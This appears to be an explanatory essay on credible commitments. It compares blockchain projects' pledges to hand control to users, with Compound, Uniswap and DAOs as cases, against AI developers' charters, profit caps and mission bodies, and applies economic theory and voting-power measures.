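# What kept and broken decentralization pledges teach about binding commitments by AI developers

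## Promises to give up control, in blockchain projects and AI companies

A decentralization pledge is a public promise by the founders of a blockchain project to hand control of it to a wider group, usually its users. Some AI developers have similarly promised that a stated mission, such as developing AI safely and for everyone's benefit, will outrank profit no matter who runs the company later. In both cases, people who hold power now promise that they or their successors will have less of it in the future.

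Founders give up little by promising early on to hand over control, because control of a young project with few users and little money is not worth much. The promise also helps to attract users, staff and investors. If the project succeeds, control becomes far more valuable, and the founder may then gain by breaking the promise. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Blockchain founders have faced it many times since 2020 and have left unusually detailed public records of what they did.

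### Who can change a blockchain project

Compound, a service for lending and borrowing digital currencies, shows most of the parts of a promise to give up control. Robert Leshner and Geoffrey Hayes founded the company behind it, Compound Labs, in San Francisco in 2017. A bank keeps its accounts on its own computers, but Compound runs on Ethereum, a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many separately owned computers keep in identical copies and update under the same rules. Its distinctive aim is that no single party can change those rules. Running on many machines doesn't set it apart, since Netflix does that too, as the research group BlockchainGov points out in its handbook for projects that want to hand over control.

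Compound consists of smart contracts, which Merk (2024), in *Why to DAO*, describes as pieces of code on a blockchain that execute functions according to predefined rules. These contracts hold the lenders' money, set interest rates by formula and sell a borrower's collateral when it no longer covers the loan, all without a person's approval. But people wrote the rules and can usually change them. *Concentration in Governance Control Across Decentralised Finance Protocols* (2025) distinguishes between using the contracts, which anyone may do, and deciding how they are configured, which is up to the people with governance rights.

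Until 2020 those people were the staff of Compound Labs. They controlled the admin key, a cryptographic key that lets its holder change or halt a project's software. Founders want such a key because early software has bugs, but users have reason to fear it. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists what the holders of emergency "guardian" accounts can do: stop a service at once, freeze users' funds and, in some cases, skip the waiting period before new code takes effect. Among the 500 contracts with the most ether, Ethereum's own currency, the paper counts about 2.5 million ether in contracts subject to an admin key. This figure is only a rough guide to founders' power, because it includes any contract whose log shows an upgrade or a change of owner. The current owner may be a founder or a voting body, or there may be no owner, since permanently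 giving up ownership leaves a similar record.

Compound Labs gave up its key on April 16, 2020. In an interview for The Block's *DeFi platform Compound launches decentralized governance token with support from Coinbase Custody* (2020), Leshner described the handover as "a single contract call". This instruction moved the administrator's role from the team's address to a contract controlled by the holders of a token, COMP. A token is a unit that a smart contract issues and people hold in accounts on the blockchain. It may give holders votes, a claim on money, or both. COMP gives them votes but no claim on revenue.

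Since then, changes to Compound have needed a token vote. Blockworks' disclosure filing *Token Transparency Compound* (2026) describes the procedure. Anyone with at least 25,000 COMP delegated to them can make a proposal. A two-day review comes before the vote, and the software carries out the decision after a further delay, called a timelock. *Definition and Detection of Centralization Defects in Smart Contracts* (2024) classes the absence of a timelock as a defect because users then cannot withdraw their tokens before a harmful change takes effect. An organization that decides by token or member votes, which software partly carries out, is called a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO).

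When control changed hands, the people who could vote were largely the people who had owned the company. The company had given the first tokens to its own shareholders and begun allocating others to its team over four years, which Leshner told The Block would spare Compound the "wild unpredictability of full decentralization". Users were to receive tokens some months later. Blockworks instead dates the change of administrator to June 2020, the month it gives for the token's launch. The stakes have since grown. Compound had a little over $24 million in outstanding loans on the day of the handover, and in 2026 the DAO approved $52 million for a single development program.

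Users who dislike what the voters decide can also fork the project, which means copying the software and continuing under different rules or different people. In 2020 a group copied Uniswap, an exchange built on Ethereum, and launched the copy as SushiSwap, with its own token as a reward for joining. Merk recounts that large sums left Uniswap within weeks, and that Uniswap issued its own token seemingly in response. The possibility of a fork therefore restrains whoever is in control, though copyright can limit forking. Compound Labs, for example, still licenses the current version of Compound on terms that restrict commercial copying for a period.

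That copyright also shows why it is hard to say who runs a project. Many have both a founding company, which built the software and often still employs its developers, and a nonprofit foundation. Compound got its foundation only in June 2025, through a DAO vote. According to Blockworks, the Compound Foundation coordinates development with about $9 million worth of COMP from the DAO, and it cannot change the lending contracts. Compound Labs cannot change them either, but it holds the copyright, and in December 2025 legal problems were still delaying its transfer of the website, domain and social media accounts to the foundation.

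Other founders set up a foundation much earlier. Miles Jennings, a lawyer at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gives two reasons in a16z crypto's *The end of the foundation era in crypto*, from June 2025. Founders originally wanted a neutral steward, with no business of its own, to hold tokens and pay for shared work. Later they also moved work to an "independent" foundation to show regulators that the project no longer depended on the company. Jennings thinks foundations have outlived their use and ordinary companies should replace them, a conclusion that would suit a firm that invests in such companies. His complaint about how foundations behave carries more weight. Some of them, he writes, hold the keys to the treasury and the right to upgrade the network, in which case the founders have only transferred central control to the foundation.

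### The progressive decentralization playbook

Compound's founders had said from the outset that they would give up control in stages. A few months before the handover, a16z published *Progressive Decentralization* (Walden, 2020), which turned that approach into general advice for founders of applications that run on a blockchain. Walden thought that blockchains themselves have to be decentralized from the beginning to be of any use.

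Walden told founders to begin by building a product that people want, and to keep full control while they did it, because a small team can test ideas and correct mistakes faster than a committee. In practice, the team keeps an admin key that lets it upgrade the software or shut it down. It should not issue a token yet, and it should say openly who is in charge, since Walden warned that pretending otherwise is a quick way to lose trust.

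Once the product has users, the team develops in the open, pays outsiders to contribute and lets the community share in decisions. It can also start to limit its own power to change the product. Walden's examples were Compound, where upgrades already took effect only 48 hours after the team issued them, and Urbit, a software project that numbers its versions downward and will make no more changes when it reaches zero. At this stage the team should also consider fees, which can pay contributors once the application is hard to leave. A rival can copy an exchange like Uniswap and charge nothing, but it can match the original's prices only if the traders' funds and the connected services all move together. That is hard to arrange, so a successful project can charge a modest fee without losing its users to a copy.

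The team hands over ownership last, by distributing tokens widely to users and contributors. These tokens carry a majority of the ownership, including both fees and control, while the company keeps enough tokens to sustain itself. Walden pictured this happening at a specific moment, when a contract creates the tokens and sends them out. He called the sequence "a possible path" and acknowledged that nobody had yet completed all the stages in order.

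Much of the essay describes ways to fail. A team that hands out tokens before it has a product attracts speculators, and one that skips the work of building a community ends up with what Walden called "decentralization theater", in which few people vote and everything still depends on the founders. Three years later, he made a similar complaint to Fortune (2023), saying that teams try to "speed run" the early steps. The playbook describes what founders should do at each stage, but it sets no deadline and names nobody who could make them move on to the next, so a founder can always say that the community is not ready. BlockchainGov lists the same weakness among the drawbacks of handing over control in rounds, which "can also lead to delaying power transfer indefinitely".

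### Why founders made the pledge

Walden gave two motives, one of which was healthy growth. People who build a business on somebody else's platform risk having its owner change the rules against them, as large internet companies have done to developers. If the users control the rules, that risk shrinks and more people are willing to build. Leshner told CoinDesk (2020) that "nobody would use bitcoin if it was run by the 'Bitcoin Corporation'".

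The other motive was securities law. In the United States, selling a security to the public brings costly registration and disclosure duties. Under the Howey test, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies, a token may count as a security if its buyers expect a profit from the efforts of others. Buyers plainly depend on the founding team while it does all the work. Walden read the SEC's statements to mean that a token might stop being a security once the project no longer relied on its founders.

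This second motive gave founders a strong selfish reason to give up control, and people are more likely to keep promises that benefit them. But it also rewarded founders for appearing to have given up control, which makes it harder to tell whether a pledge was sincere. Jennings, whose firm promoted the playbook, concedes that the SEC's approach encouraged founders to "abandon, obscure, or otherwise forgo involvement" in their networks. He preferred the bills then before Congress, which would base the test on who controls a network, regardless of who works on it.

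The law is still unsettled. On August 18, 2026, the SEC proposed rules that would let small projects raise up to $5 million over four years without registering, with a separate exemption for larger offerings (WilmerHale, *A Step Towards Clarity*, 2026). The proposal also includes a safe harbor that could eventually free some projects from securities law (Law360, *SEC Proposes Long-Awaited Crypto Offering Exemptions*). On September 15 the Senate declined, by 49 votes to 50, to take up the CLARITY Act, a bill to regulate the crypto market as a whole (EconoTimes, *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback*, 2026). If lighter rules take effect, founders will lose part of their reason to hand over control.

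Founders also had a financial motive, which they discussed less. Merk compared the public statements around the handovers at Uniswap and at Optimism, a network that makes Ethereum cheaper to use, with those of a16z, which had invested in both. Founders and investors in both projects received large allocations of tokens but hardly mentioned them. No one described giving up a right, either. Users gained votes, while the founding companies kept their shares and their own management. Merk studied only three sets of statements and does not generalize from them, but the pattern fits Compound, where the company's shareholders received about 2.4 million COMP tokens and its founders and team another 2.2 million.

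### What AI companies have promised

AI developers have used three main kinds of pledge. The first is a charter, a published statement of the company's purpose and the principles it says it will follow even when they conflict with its commercial interests. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published one in 2018. A charter alone does not prevent the company from revising it.

A profit cap limits what investors may earn and sends the excess to a nonprofit. OpenAI adopted one in 2019, when it began taking outside investment. The cap was meant to give the public most of the gain if AI became enormously profitable.

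A mission body is a trust, foundation or board that has power over a company in order to protect the company's purpose. For example, OpenAI's nonprofit controls its business. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, five trustees who own no shares in the company elect a majority of the directors, according to *AI Governance*, a June 2026 essay from Variant, the investment fund Walden co-founded.

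Both companies are also public benefit corporations (PBCs); OpenAI's business became one in October 2025. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' returns against the interests of the people it affects and a public benefit named in its charter, here meaning the legal document that establishes the company. At least every two years, the directors report to the shareholders on how they have pursued that benefit. Variant stresses that much stays the same, since the shareholders still elect the board and a simple majority of them can drop the PBC status. The form dates from 2010 in Maryland and 2013 in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered. Blockchain founders use it too. Optimism's founding company was a PBC, and Jennings recommends the form to others.

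A founder can keep a pledge to spread power while breaking a pledge to protect a mission, or the reverse. A 2024 proposal, which has not gone ahead, would have set aside 30% of Compound's reserves for COMP holders who locked up their tokens. If voters had passed it, they would have been paying themselves, but Compound would have been just as decentralized. At a company that has pledged to protect a mission, a similar payment could breach the pledge if it left the mission short of money, no matter how many people had voted for it.

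Protecting a mission may require power to stay in few hands, because somebody has to be able to overrule managers and shareholders who want something else. Anthropic relies on five trustees who choose most of its board to keep its promise, an arrangement that would embarrass a project that had promised decentralization. The two kinds of pledge also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) remarks that DAO governance is unusually observable, and anyone can look up which address administers Compound today. To judge whether an AI company put its mission first in a particular decision, an outsider would have to know the directors' alternatives and reasons, and much of that evidence stays private.

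## What makes a promise credible

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to expect the promiser to keep even when breaking it would benefit the promiser. It gives outsiders who cannot see a company's reasons another ground for trusting what the company promises.

A promise needs more than stated good intentions to be credible, because a dishonest person can state the same intentions. In *The Credible Executive*, Posner and Vermeule (2006) describe how this hurts honest American presidents. Voters who cannot tell a well-meaning president from an ill-meaning one will withhold powers from both, including powers they would have liked the honest one to have. A president can win some trust by appointing people from the other party, making decisions more transparent or accepting strict liability for abuses. Posner and Vermeule acknowledge that such measures usually mean giving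 up some control, which a founder who merely declares that the mission comes first has not done.

While American securities law rewarded founders for giving up control, an observer could safely predict that many of them would, even if none had committed to doing so. If the law changed, that prediction would no longer be safe, but a credible commitment should still hold.

Threats resemble promises more closely, since both bind people to do something they would rather not do. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. A union that wins its raise by threatening a strike, for example, never has to strike. But a promise has to be kept after it has worked, when the lender has handed over the money or the users have arrived, and the promiser already has what they wanted. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, adds that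 people make credible commitments to support exchange and credible threats to gain an advantage over a rival.

### Time inconsistency

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained why people may not believe even a well-meaning promiser. One of their examples is a flood plain where building would be bad for society. The government announces that it will never pay for dams and levees there. If people believed the announcement, they would not build. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is the better policy, and people can foresee that the government will do so. They therefore build, and the army's engineers put up the dams and levees. A law against building there would have avoided the expense.

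Patents raise the same difficulty. The prospect of a patent encourages people to fund research, but once the invention exists, the public would benefit if anyone could copy it freely. Hardly anyone recommends canceling patents at that point. Governments treat patent law as a general rule and consider how it affects future inventors.

Kydland and Prescott put the problem into a model with two periods. Let x₁ and x₂ stand for what private people do in each period, π₁ and π₂ for the government's policies, and S for social welfare, which the government wants to make as large as possible. People look ahead, so x₁ depends partly on the π₂ they expect. Judged from the start, the best π₂ satisfies:

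(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The first two terms measure how the later policy affects welfare once it is in place, the first through people's behavior at that time and the second directly. The remaining term, which begins with ∂x₁/∂π₂, measures how expecting that policy affected welfare by changing people's earlier behavior. By the second period x₁ can no longer change, so a government that chooses afresh ignores this term and picks a different π₂ from the one it should have promised. The two choices agree only when the term is zero, either because the expectation changed nobody's behavior or because the change did not affect welfare.

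The best-known application is inflation. Suppose unemployment falls below its normal rate only when prices rise faster than people expected. A government will then be tempted each year to allow a little surprise inflation. Once people come to expect it, the country has higher inflation and the same unemployment as before.

Nobody in these examples is greedy or short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott's government considers the entire future at every step, and lacks only a reason to honor expectations that people have already acted on. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, found it surprising that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, which have no conflicting interests. Choosing better founders is therefore only a partial remedy. Investors contribute money, users make deposits and employees put in years of work before the founder has to give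 anything up. When that time comes, a conscientious founder may sincerely conclude that everyone would be better off if the founder stayed in charge.

### Giving up options and posting hostages

Schelling's answer was a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" is unconvincing if the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total. A seller who knows about the bet can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

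The weak point is the third person. The seller can offer that person a modest sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third person with nothing. Schelling concluded that a penalty owed to someone else only moves the negotiation to that person. The penalty binds the buyer if the holder of the bet is hard to reach, if there are too many holders to buy off, or if the holder's livelihood depends on never renegotiating. The trustees of a mission body are in much the same position as the third person, and the same questions apply to them.

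Being bound can also be an advantage. Textbooks list both the right to sue and the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal rights, and Schelling explained why a corporation would want the second. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow, because it could not convince lenders that it must repay.

Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, distinguishes binding devices that remove an option from those that leave it open but attach a penalty. Hernán Cortés removed an option when he sank his ships in Mexico so that neither he nor his men could retreat. A man who wants to lose weight attaches a penalty when he authorizes his boss to cut his pay by 5% for each kilo he gains. A blockchain founder who destroys the only admin key likewise removes an option, while one who stakes a reputation on a public promise only adds a penalty for breaking it.

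Rules rarely remove options as thoroughly as Cortés did, because people who can make a rule can usually repeal it. Sánchez-Cuenca gives the example of Article 79 of Germany's constitution, which prohibits amending certain fundamental articles. He argues that legislators could amend Article 79 itself, and that the entire constitution would lapse if enough people stopped accepting it.

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle called a commitment motivational if the promiser still wants to do the promised thing when the time comes, and imperative if the promiser has no choice. Sánchez-Cuenca objects that the motivational kind is not a commitment, since a person who already wants to do something need not bind himself to it. Even if he is right about the word, the distinction matters for judging evidence. When a founder hands over control because doing so benefits him, the promise has not been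 tested, so the useful cases are those in which the promiser no longer wanted to keep it.

#### Williamson's hostages

A promiser can also hand over something valuable that he loses if he breaks the promise. Williamson calls this a hostage, after the medieval practice of giving hostages, and works out how large it should be in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). In his model, a supplier must buy specialized equipment that will be worthless if the customer cancels. The customer does not yet know how much the finished product will be worth to him.

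Suppose, for example, that the equipment costs 10, making the product costs a further 20, and the product's value to the customer could be anything from 0 to 100, all equally likely. If the customer can cancel for free, the supplier needs a price of about 35.5 to break even on average. The customer then cancels whenever the product is worth less to him than that price, even if it is worth more than the 20 it would cost to make. Now suppose the customer posts a hostage of 10, which the supplier keeps if he cancels. The supplier can then break even at a price of 30. Because canceling costs the customer 10, he accepts the product whenever it is worth more than 20, the cost of making it, which is the efficient result. His average gain rises from about 20.8 to 22.

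The customer therefore benefits from being able to bind himself, much as a founder who can make a believable pledge attracts users and investors on better terms. In Williamson's model, the hostage works best when it is worth as much as the investment at risk and the supplier values it as much as the customer does. But a supplier who values it highly may look for a pretext to keep it, for example by cooperating so grudgingly that the customer has to cancel. A hostage that only the customer values avoids this temptation, but it leaves the supplier without compensation if the customer cancels.

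### The cheapest escape route

These arguments lead to a simple condition. An escape route is any lawful or practical way for the promiser to stop keeping the promise, such as amending it, replacing its guardian or moving the business. Let G be the gain from breaking the promise and c₁, c₂, …, cₙ the costs of the available routes. Each cost includes everything the promiser would lose by taking that route, from penalties and legal fees to customers and reputation. The promise holds while:

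G < min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

A founder might owe a fixed penalty of 50 for keeping control past an agreed date (the numbers are again only illustrative). Breaking the promise leaves the founder 40 worse off if control is worth 10, but 950 better off if the project succeeds and control comes to be worth 1,000. The founder's character and the wording of the pledge may be the same in both cases.

A pledge's credibility depends only on the cheapest way to escape it. Suppose a company could escape its pledge by fighting a lawsuit at a cost of 5,000, buying out a guardian for 3,000, or amending its bylaws for 30. The pledge fails as soon as breaking it is worth more than 30. Another safeguard that costs 10,000 to break would make the pledge look stronger, but the company could still amend its bylaws for 30. Closing the amendment route would raise the threshold to 3,000.

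The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 was a weak commitment, mainly because the United States Congress could repeal it as easily as it had passed it. The act was meant to balance the federal budget by 1991 through automatic spending cuts whenever the deficit exceeded its targets. As Sánchez-Cuenca recounts, Congress exempted some important programs and changed the schedule of cuts in 1987. It repealed the act in 1990, and the deficit for 1991 was $265 billion.

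A penalty also deters less if the promiser may escape it. If a breach has probability q of being noticed and punished, a penalty of F has an expected value of only qF. With one chance in ten, the penalty of 50 is worth only 5 and no longer protects even a promise worth 10. Vague promises lower q because breaches are hard to identify. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that countries with sound policies would get more aid and others less. It had not fixed the base figures, so nobody could have checked afterward whether it had changed any country's aid, and Schelling reports that this made the promise hard to believe. He recommended tying promises to visible acts, even somewhat arbitrary ones.

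Penalties must also grow with the gain from breaking the promise. A penalty of s times the gain G, enforced with probability q, deters a breach only if qs is greater than 1. If enforcement is certain, the promiser must lose more than the gain; if it succeeds half the time, more than twice the gain. Few companies that had already become valuable would agree to such terms, and a bankrupt one could not pay. Lowering G is sometimes easier. A profit cap such as OpenAI's reduces what investors can gain by abandoning a mission, provided that removing the cap is also expensive.

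#### England before and after 1688

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes how the English Crown broke its promises. In 1604–05 James I took a forced loan of £111,891, nominally for a year, and in December 1609 he still owed £20,363 of it. He also sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number of baronets. He then sold more, and by 1622 the price had dropped to £220.

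Parliament and the courts tried to block particular abuses. Judges ruled against royal monopolies, and a statute of 1624 stopped the Crown from selling new ones over existing trades. The Crown got around both because it could make rules by proclamation, overturn unwelcome judgments in its own court, the Star Chamber, and dismiss judges, as it did Chief Justices Coke and Crew. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, but after 1660 the restored monarchy got around Parliament another way, by rewriting the charters of English towns so that they would stop electing its opponents.

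The settlement that followed the Glorious Revolution of 1688 made it harder for the Crown to break its promises to lenders. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of its loans. Parliament could audit spending, the prerogative courts were gone, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Charles I and James II had both lost the throne, which warned later monarchs against defying Parliament. Parliament also voted enough taxes to pay for the government, so the Crown had less reason to break its word. Between 1688 and 1697 government borrowing grew more than tenfold, which North and Weingast read as proof that lenders now trusted the Crown.

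In "Constitutions and Commitment" (1989), North and Weingast doubt that reputation alone could have made the English Crown's promises to repay its loans credible. A ruler who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay, but wars threatened rulers' survival, and a ruler who may not survive cares little about future loans. By the same logic, reputation gives a company the least reason to keep a pledge when the company is at risk of failing.

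#### When to make the promise

Schelling proposed splitting a large bargain into small steps, so that cheating at any one gains little and forfeits the rest. In progressive decentralization, founders also give up control in stages, but they have no later stages to forfeit if they cheat at the last one. Walden's playbook leaves ownership, the most valuable part, until that last stage.

An early promise is also easier to obtain. Sánchez-Cuenca points out that whatever makes a commitment hard to undo tends to make it hard to adopt. A legislature too divided to repeal a law will seldom manage to pass one. Constitutions can avoid this problem when a simple majority can adopt them but only a larger one can amend them. Founders can similarly bind themselves more easily while control is still worth little to them. Once control is valuable, the pressures that make a commitment necessary will also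 shape its terms. For example, a government already under pressure from an industry may commit itself to paying subsidies instead of ending them.

### Objections

The usual emblem of self-binding is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens. The philosopher Jon Elster did much to popularize the image, but later changed his mind about applying it to constitutions. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that framers often want to bind other people, such as rivals and later generations, and give up little themselves. Sánchez-Cuenca illustrates the difference between binding others and binding oneself with two constitutional amendments. A government that dislikes Sunday shopping and bans it in the constitution has bound shopkeepers and its successors, whereas one that forbids itself to subsidize state companies has given up something it will later want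 to do.

A founder's pledge meant to bind whoever runs the company later may have more in common with the ban on Sunday shopping. Elster's point doesn't undermine the escape-route condition, which applies to whoever is in charge at the time, regardless of who wrote the rule. But it does weaken the usual justification, because successors never agreed to the promise and may know more than the founder did. In *Ulysses Rebound*, Rothwell (2025) defends constitutional commitment by rejecting the premise that a real commitment has to be self-imposed. The pledge may then still count as a commitment, but why the founder's judgment should prevail still needs explaining.

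No contract can foresee every case. In 1986, the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart drew attention to the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. According to Nicita and Vatiero's summary of the research on such incomplete contracts, people invest too little when the gaps expose them to opportunism. In a pledge, the gaps may matter more than the text. A promise to benefit humanity leaves nearly everything open, so the person who interprets it holds most of the power. Schelling noted that a promiser who wants to retreat looks for a new reading of the old commitment, and a vague promise offers many. A precise promise avoids this problem but may protect the measure rather than the purpose, as when a company pays its salespeople for sales because it cannot observe their effort.

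A binding promise is also harder to adapt when circumstances change. *Dynamic commitment and imperfect policy rules* considers a government that can commit only to simple rules but may still commit tomorrow if it does not do so today. The option to wait gives a government that still has discretion a reason to keep it for a while, and gives one that already follows a rule a reason not to drop it hastily. More uncertainty strengthens both reasons. AI developers face a great deal of uncertainty, so this is a serious argument against early, rigid pledges. But it assumes that the promiser will still be willing to commit later, and a founder's willingness is likely to shrink as control becomes more valuable.

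Delegation offers a compromise, but it has its own danger. A guardian controlled by the promiser will do whatever the promiser wants, so a credible guardian needs independence, which it can misuse. In 1934, members of Congress, who had trouble resisting their local industries' demands for protection, let the president cut tariffs through trade agreements. They capped the cuts at 50% and granted the power for only three years, after which Congress had to renew it. Such limits keep mistakes small, but requiring renewal also gives the promiser a regular chance to take the power back.

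Historians and economists have also challenged the English example. North and Weingast admit that their account contains "strong elements of 'Whig' history", because they begin with the problems that the winners of 1688 wanted to solve. The growth in borrowing is weaker evidence than it looks, since King William needed money for an expensive war with France. Gregory Clark (1996) found no sign in private rates of return that property became more secure after 1688, and Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) showed that Britain's borrowing costs stayed high for decades.

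Stasavage (2001), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, argues that dividing power among several bodies that can each veto a decision does not guarantee that any of them wants to protect lenders. Landowners pay the taxes that service government debt, so a parliament full of landowners rather than bondholders might welcome a default. Whether vetoes help depends on which coalitions form and what they want. The escape-route condition still holds under this criticism, but requiring a second signature makes an escape route harder to use only if the person who has to sign would sometimes refuse.

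### Five questions to ask about a pledge

The theory suggests five questions to ask about any promise to give up power. Compound's handover of its admin key in 2020 shows how to apply them.

1. What exactly does the promiser promise? The Mercatus Center's *Institutional Transition and the Problem of Credible Commitment* maintains that the content of a commitment matters even more than the ability to make one. Compound moved decisions to a token vote. It did not promise that the tokens would be widely held or that voters would put borrowers and lenders first.

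2. Who can change the promise? The answer should cover indirect changes, such as replacing the guardian or moving the business to another entity. At Compound the token holders can change the software, including the rules by which they vote.

3. Who can see a breach, and how soon? Compound's administrator and proposals are public, but a private agreement among large token holders would be much harder to detect.

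4. Who can act on a breach, and would they want to? Compound's users can withdraw their money during the delay before a decision takes effect, and they have an obvious interest in doing so. People who can only complain, or whose jobs depend on the promiser, provide less protection.

5. What does a breach cost the promiser? If Compound's founders wanted control back, they would need to win a token vote, so the cost depends on how many votes they already have and what the rest would take to buy or persuade. The figure to compare it with is the value of control if the project succeeds, which may be many times its value on the day of the promise.

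## What counts as handing over control

Proof of Humanity is a blockchain registry of real people in which every registered person has one vote. Under its rules, it is independent of its founders, Kleros and the Democracy Earth Foundation, but according to BlockchainGov, Kleros employs most of the registry's developers and supplies a key part of its technology. In 2022, the members disagreed about the project's direction and split it into two versions with separate constitutions. Only the version that Kleros supported still seems to be active.

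The members had formal control of Proof of Humanity, meaning the decision rights that the rules or the code assign. Kleros had a good deal of effective control, meaning the ability to decide what happens in practice. An outsider can easily look up formal control on a blockchain, but has to find out who votes, who writes the software, who pays for it and who owns the name to judge effective control.

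### Powers that founders can keep

The BlockchainGov handbook *How to Exit to Community* (Tara Merk, Primavera De Filippi, Morshed Mannan and Nathan Schneider, August 2026) classifies the powers that founders, their investors and early employees may keep after a handover.

Governance power can be a formal role in decisions or informal influence from reputation and contacts. The handbook groups the two together, but informal power is worth treating separately because no contract can transfer it. When Andre Cronje announced that he was leaving the field, the price of Yearn Finance's token plunged, even though he had not worked on the investment service, which he founded, for over a year.

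Economic power comes from owning tokens or shares, or from funding the organization. Circles Coop, a German cooperative that ran a local digital currency in Berlin, belonged to its members but depended on one funder, the founder of the blockchain company Gnosis. The funder's interests were hard to reconcile with the members'. The cooperative closed in January 2024 after the subsidies ran out, and Gnosis took over nearly all the project's assets.

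Founders have legal power if they still own the copyright, trademarks or web addresses. Aave Labs, for example, kept the main website of the lending service Aave, so it could redirect some of the fees the site earned. Technical power belongs to whoever employs the engineers or supplies essential software, as Kleros does for Proof of Humanity.

A founding team can also give up all of these powers. The handbook's example is MakerDAO, the lending project behind the digital currency DAI, whose foundation dissolved itself in 2021. But dissolving an organization doesn't end the influence of the people who ran it. MakerDAO's founder later returned with a plan to reorganize the project, and the token holders adopted it.

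These powers also combine. In *Report on Blockchain Governance Dynamics*, De Filippi, Cossar and colleagues examined eleven networks through documents and interviews. They found that founding companies and foundations often hold a large minority of the tokens, too few to decide alone, and also have influence in other ways. Most of these organizations also lack an open procedure for choosing their boards or holding them to account. A company with 20% of the votes, the only experienced developers and the best-known website may be harder to overrule than an investor with 40% and nothing else.

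### What founders can transfer

Founders can hand over the code, the treasury, the intellectual property or all three, at once or in stages. Uniswap gave its token holders control over whether the exchange charges a fee for itself, and made other parts of the software impossible to change. Decentraland, a virtual world, gave its DAO a treasury of 222 million tokens, to be released over ten years. The songwriter Jonathan Mann, who has released a song every day since 2009, transferred the rights to those songs to a cooperative of his listeners.

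The assets founders keep limit the value of those they transfer. Token holders who control a treasury but not the brand can hire new developers, but only to work under a different name. Making code unchangeable is a different kind of handover, because the founders lose control without anybody else gaining it. Users no longer have to trust founders or token holders, but nobody can correct a mistake in the code.

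A founding team may also hand over only part of the decision process. Kölbel, Binder and Weinhardt, in *Are Blockchains Really Decentralized?*, separate the right to create and carry out proposals from the right to approve and monitor them. If the founding team keeps the first right, voters can reject its plans but cannot make it carry out their own.

Even the way a ballot is written may affect the result. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) finds that votes tend to vary with which option the proposal's author prefers, the stance an option takes and its place in the list. But proposal authors may favor popular options and list them first, so this does not prove that the ballot's design changes anyone's mind.

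### What fourteen handovers can show

The handbook draws on 14 handovers since 2020 and on its authors' work with blockchain projects. It includes written cases on ten of the handovers, describing why each project handed over control, how ready it was, what went wrong and how things turned out. The cases range from a large exchange to Mann's cooperative and include failures such as Circles Coop.

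The authors favor community ownership. They describe "exit to community" as a more ambitious form of progressive decentralization, guided by cooperative values, and wrote the handbook to help founders achieve it. They also asked members of the projects to review the cases, which helps catch factual errors but may have softened some criticism.

One well-documented case is enough to establish that a company can lose its formal powers and keep its technical ones. But the handbook cannot show how often founders keep their pledges, because its 14 projects are not a random sample of all those that made one. Every project in the sample at least began a handover, so founders who promised one and never started are missing. According to the publisher's description, most blockchain projects promised decentralization and few delivered it. That may well be true, but these 14 handovers are not evidence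 for it.

The cases also don't establish how much power the new owners have. The case study of ENS, a naming service for Ethereum, concludes that users ended up with more control than the core contributors because they received 25% of the tokens and the contributors about 19%. But a quarter of the tokens spread over thousands of accounts can have less influence on votes than a fifth held by a few people who always vote.

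### How to measure voting power

Suppose a DAO has issued 1,000 tokens, each worth one vote. Holders activate their votes by delegating them to themselves or someone else, and so far they have activated only 200. Delegate A has 80 of these, B has 30, C has 20, D has 15, E has 10, and 45 others have one each. In a typical vote, only A, B and C take part.

The simplest measure is the share of votes held by the largest voters. A has 40% of the delegated votes, and the ten largest delegates together have 80%. The Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of voters who can form a majority, is 2 because A and B together have 110 of the 200 delegated votes. A, B and C cast 130 votes, so turnout is 13% of all tokens.

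Delegate A controls 8% of the tokens, 40% of the delegated votes and about 62% of the votes cast. A therefore wins every typical vote alone, even though the Nakamoto coefficient suggests that a majority requires two delegates. The coefficient assumes that every delegate votes, and the lower the turnout, the further a DAO is from that.

Many DAOs also set a quorum, a minimum number of votes for a valid decision. If the quorum is 60, A can meet it alone. The other delegates could still defeat A's proposal, but they would have to cast more than 80 of their 120 votes against it.

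Economists often add up the squares of all the shares, a measure called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. With sⱼ as the share of delegate j:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The result here is about 0.20, which means the votes are about as concentrated as if five delegates held equal shares.

Small choices in the analysis can change these results. Ignoring the 45 smallest delegates reduces the total to 155 votes, which gives A a majority and lowers the Nakamoto coefficient to 1, although nobody's votes have changed. The coefficient is also 1 if A and B are two addresses of the same person. In *SoK*, Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues (2025) tested choices of this kind on data about token ownership and block production, and found that they change the result enough that someone could manipulate it. They also found that, on blockchains such as Bitcoin where computers compete to add blocks, the number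 of participants is a poor indicator of how evenly they share power.

### How concentrated the votes are

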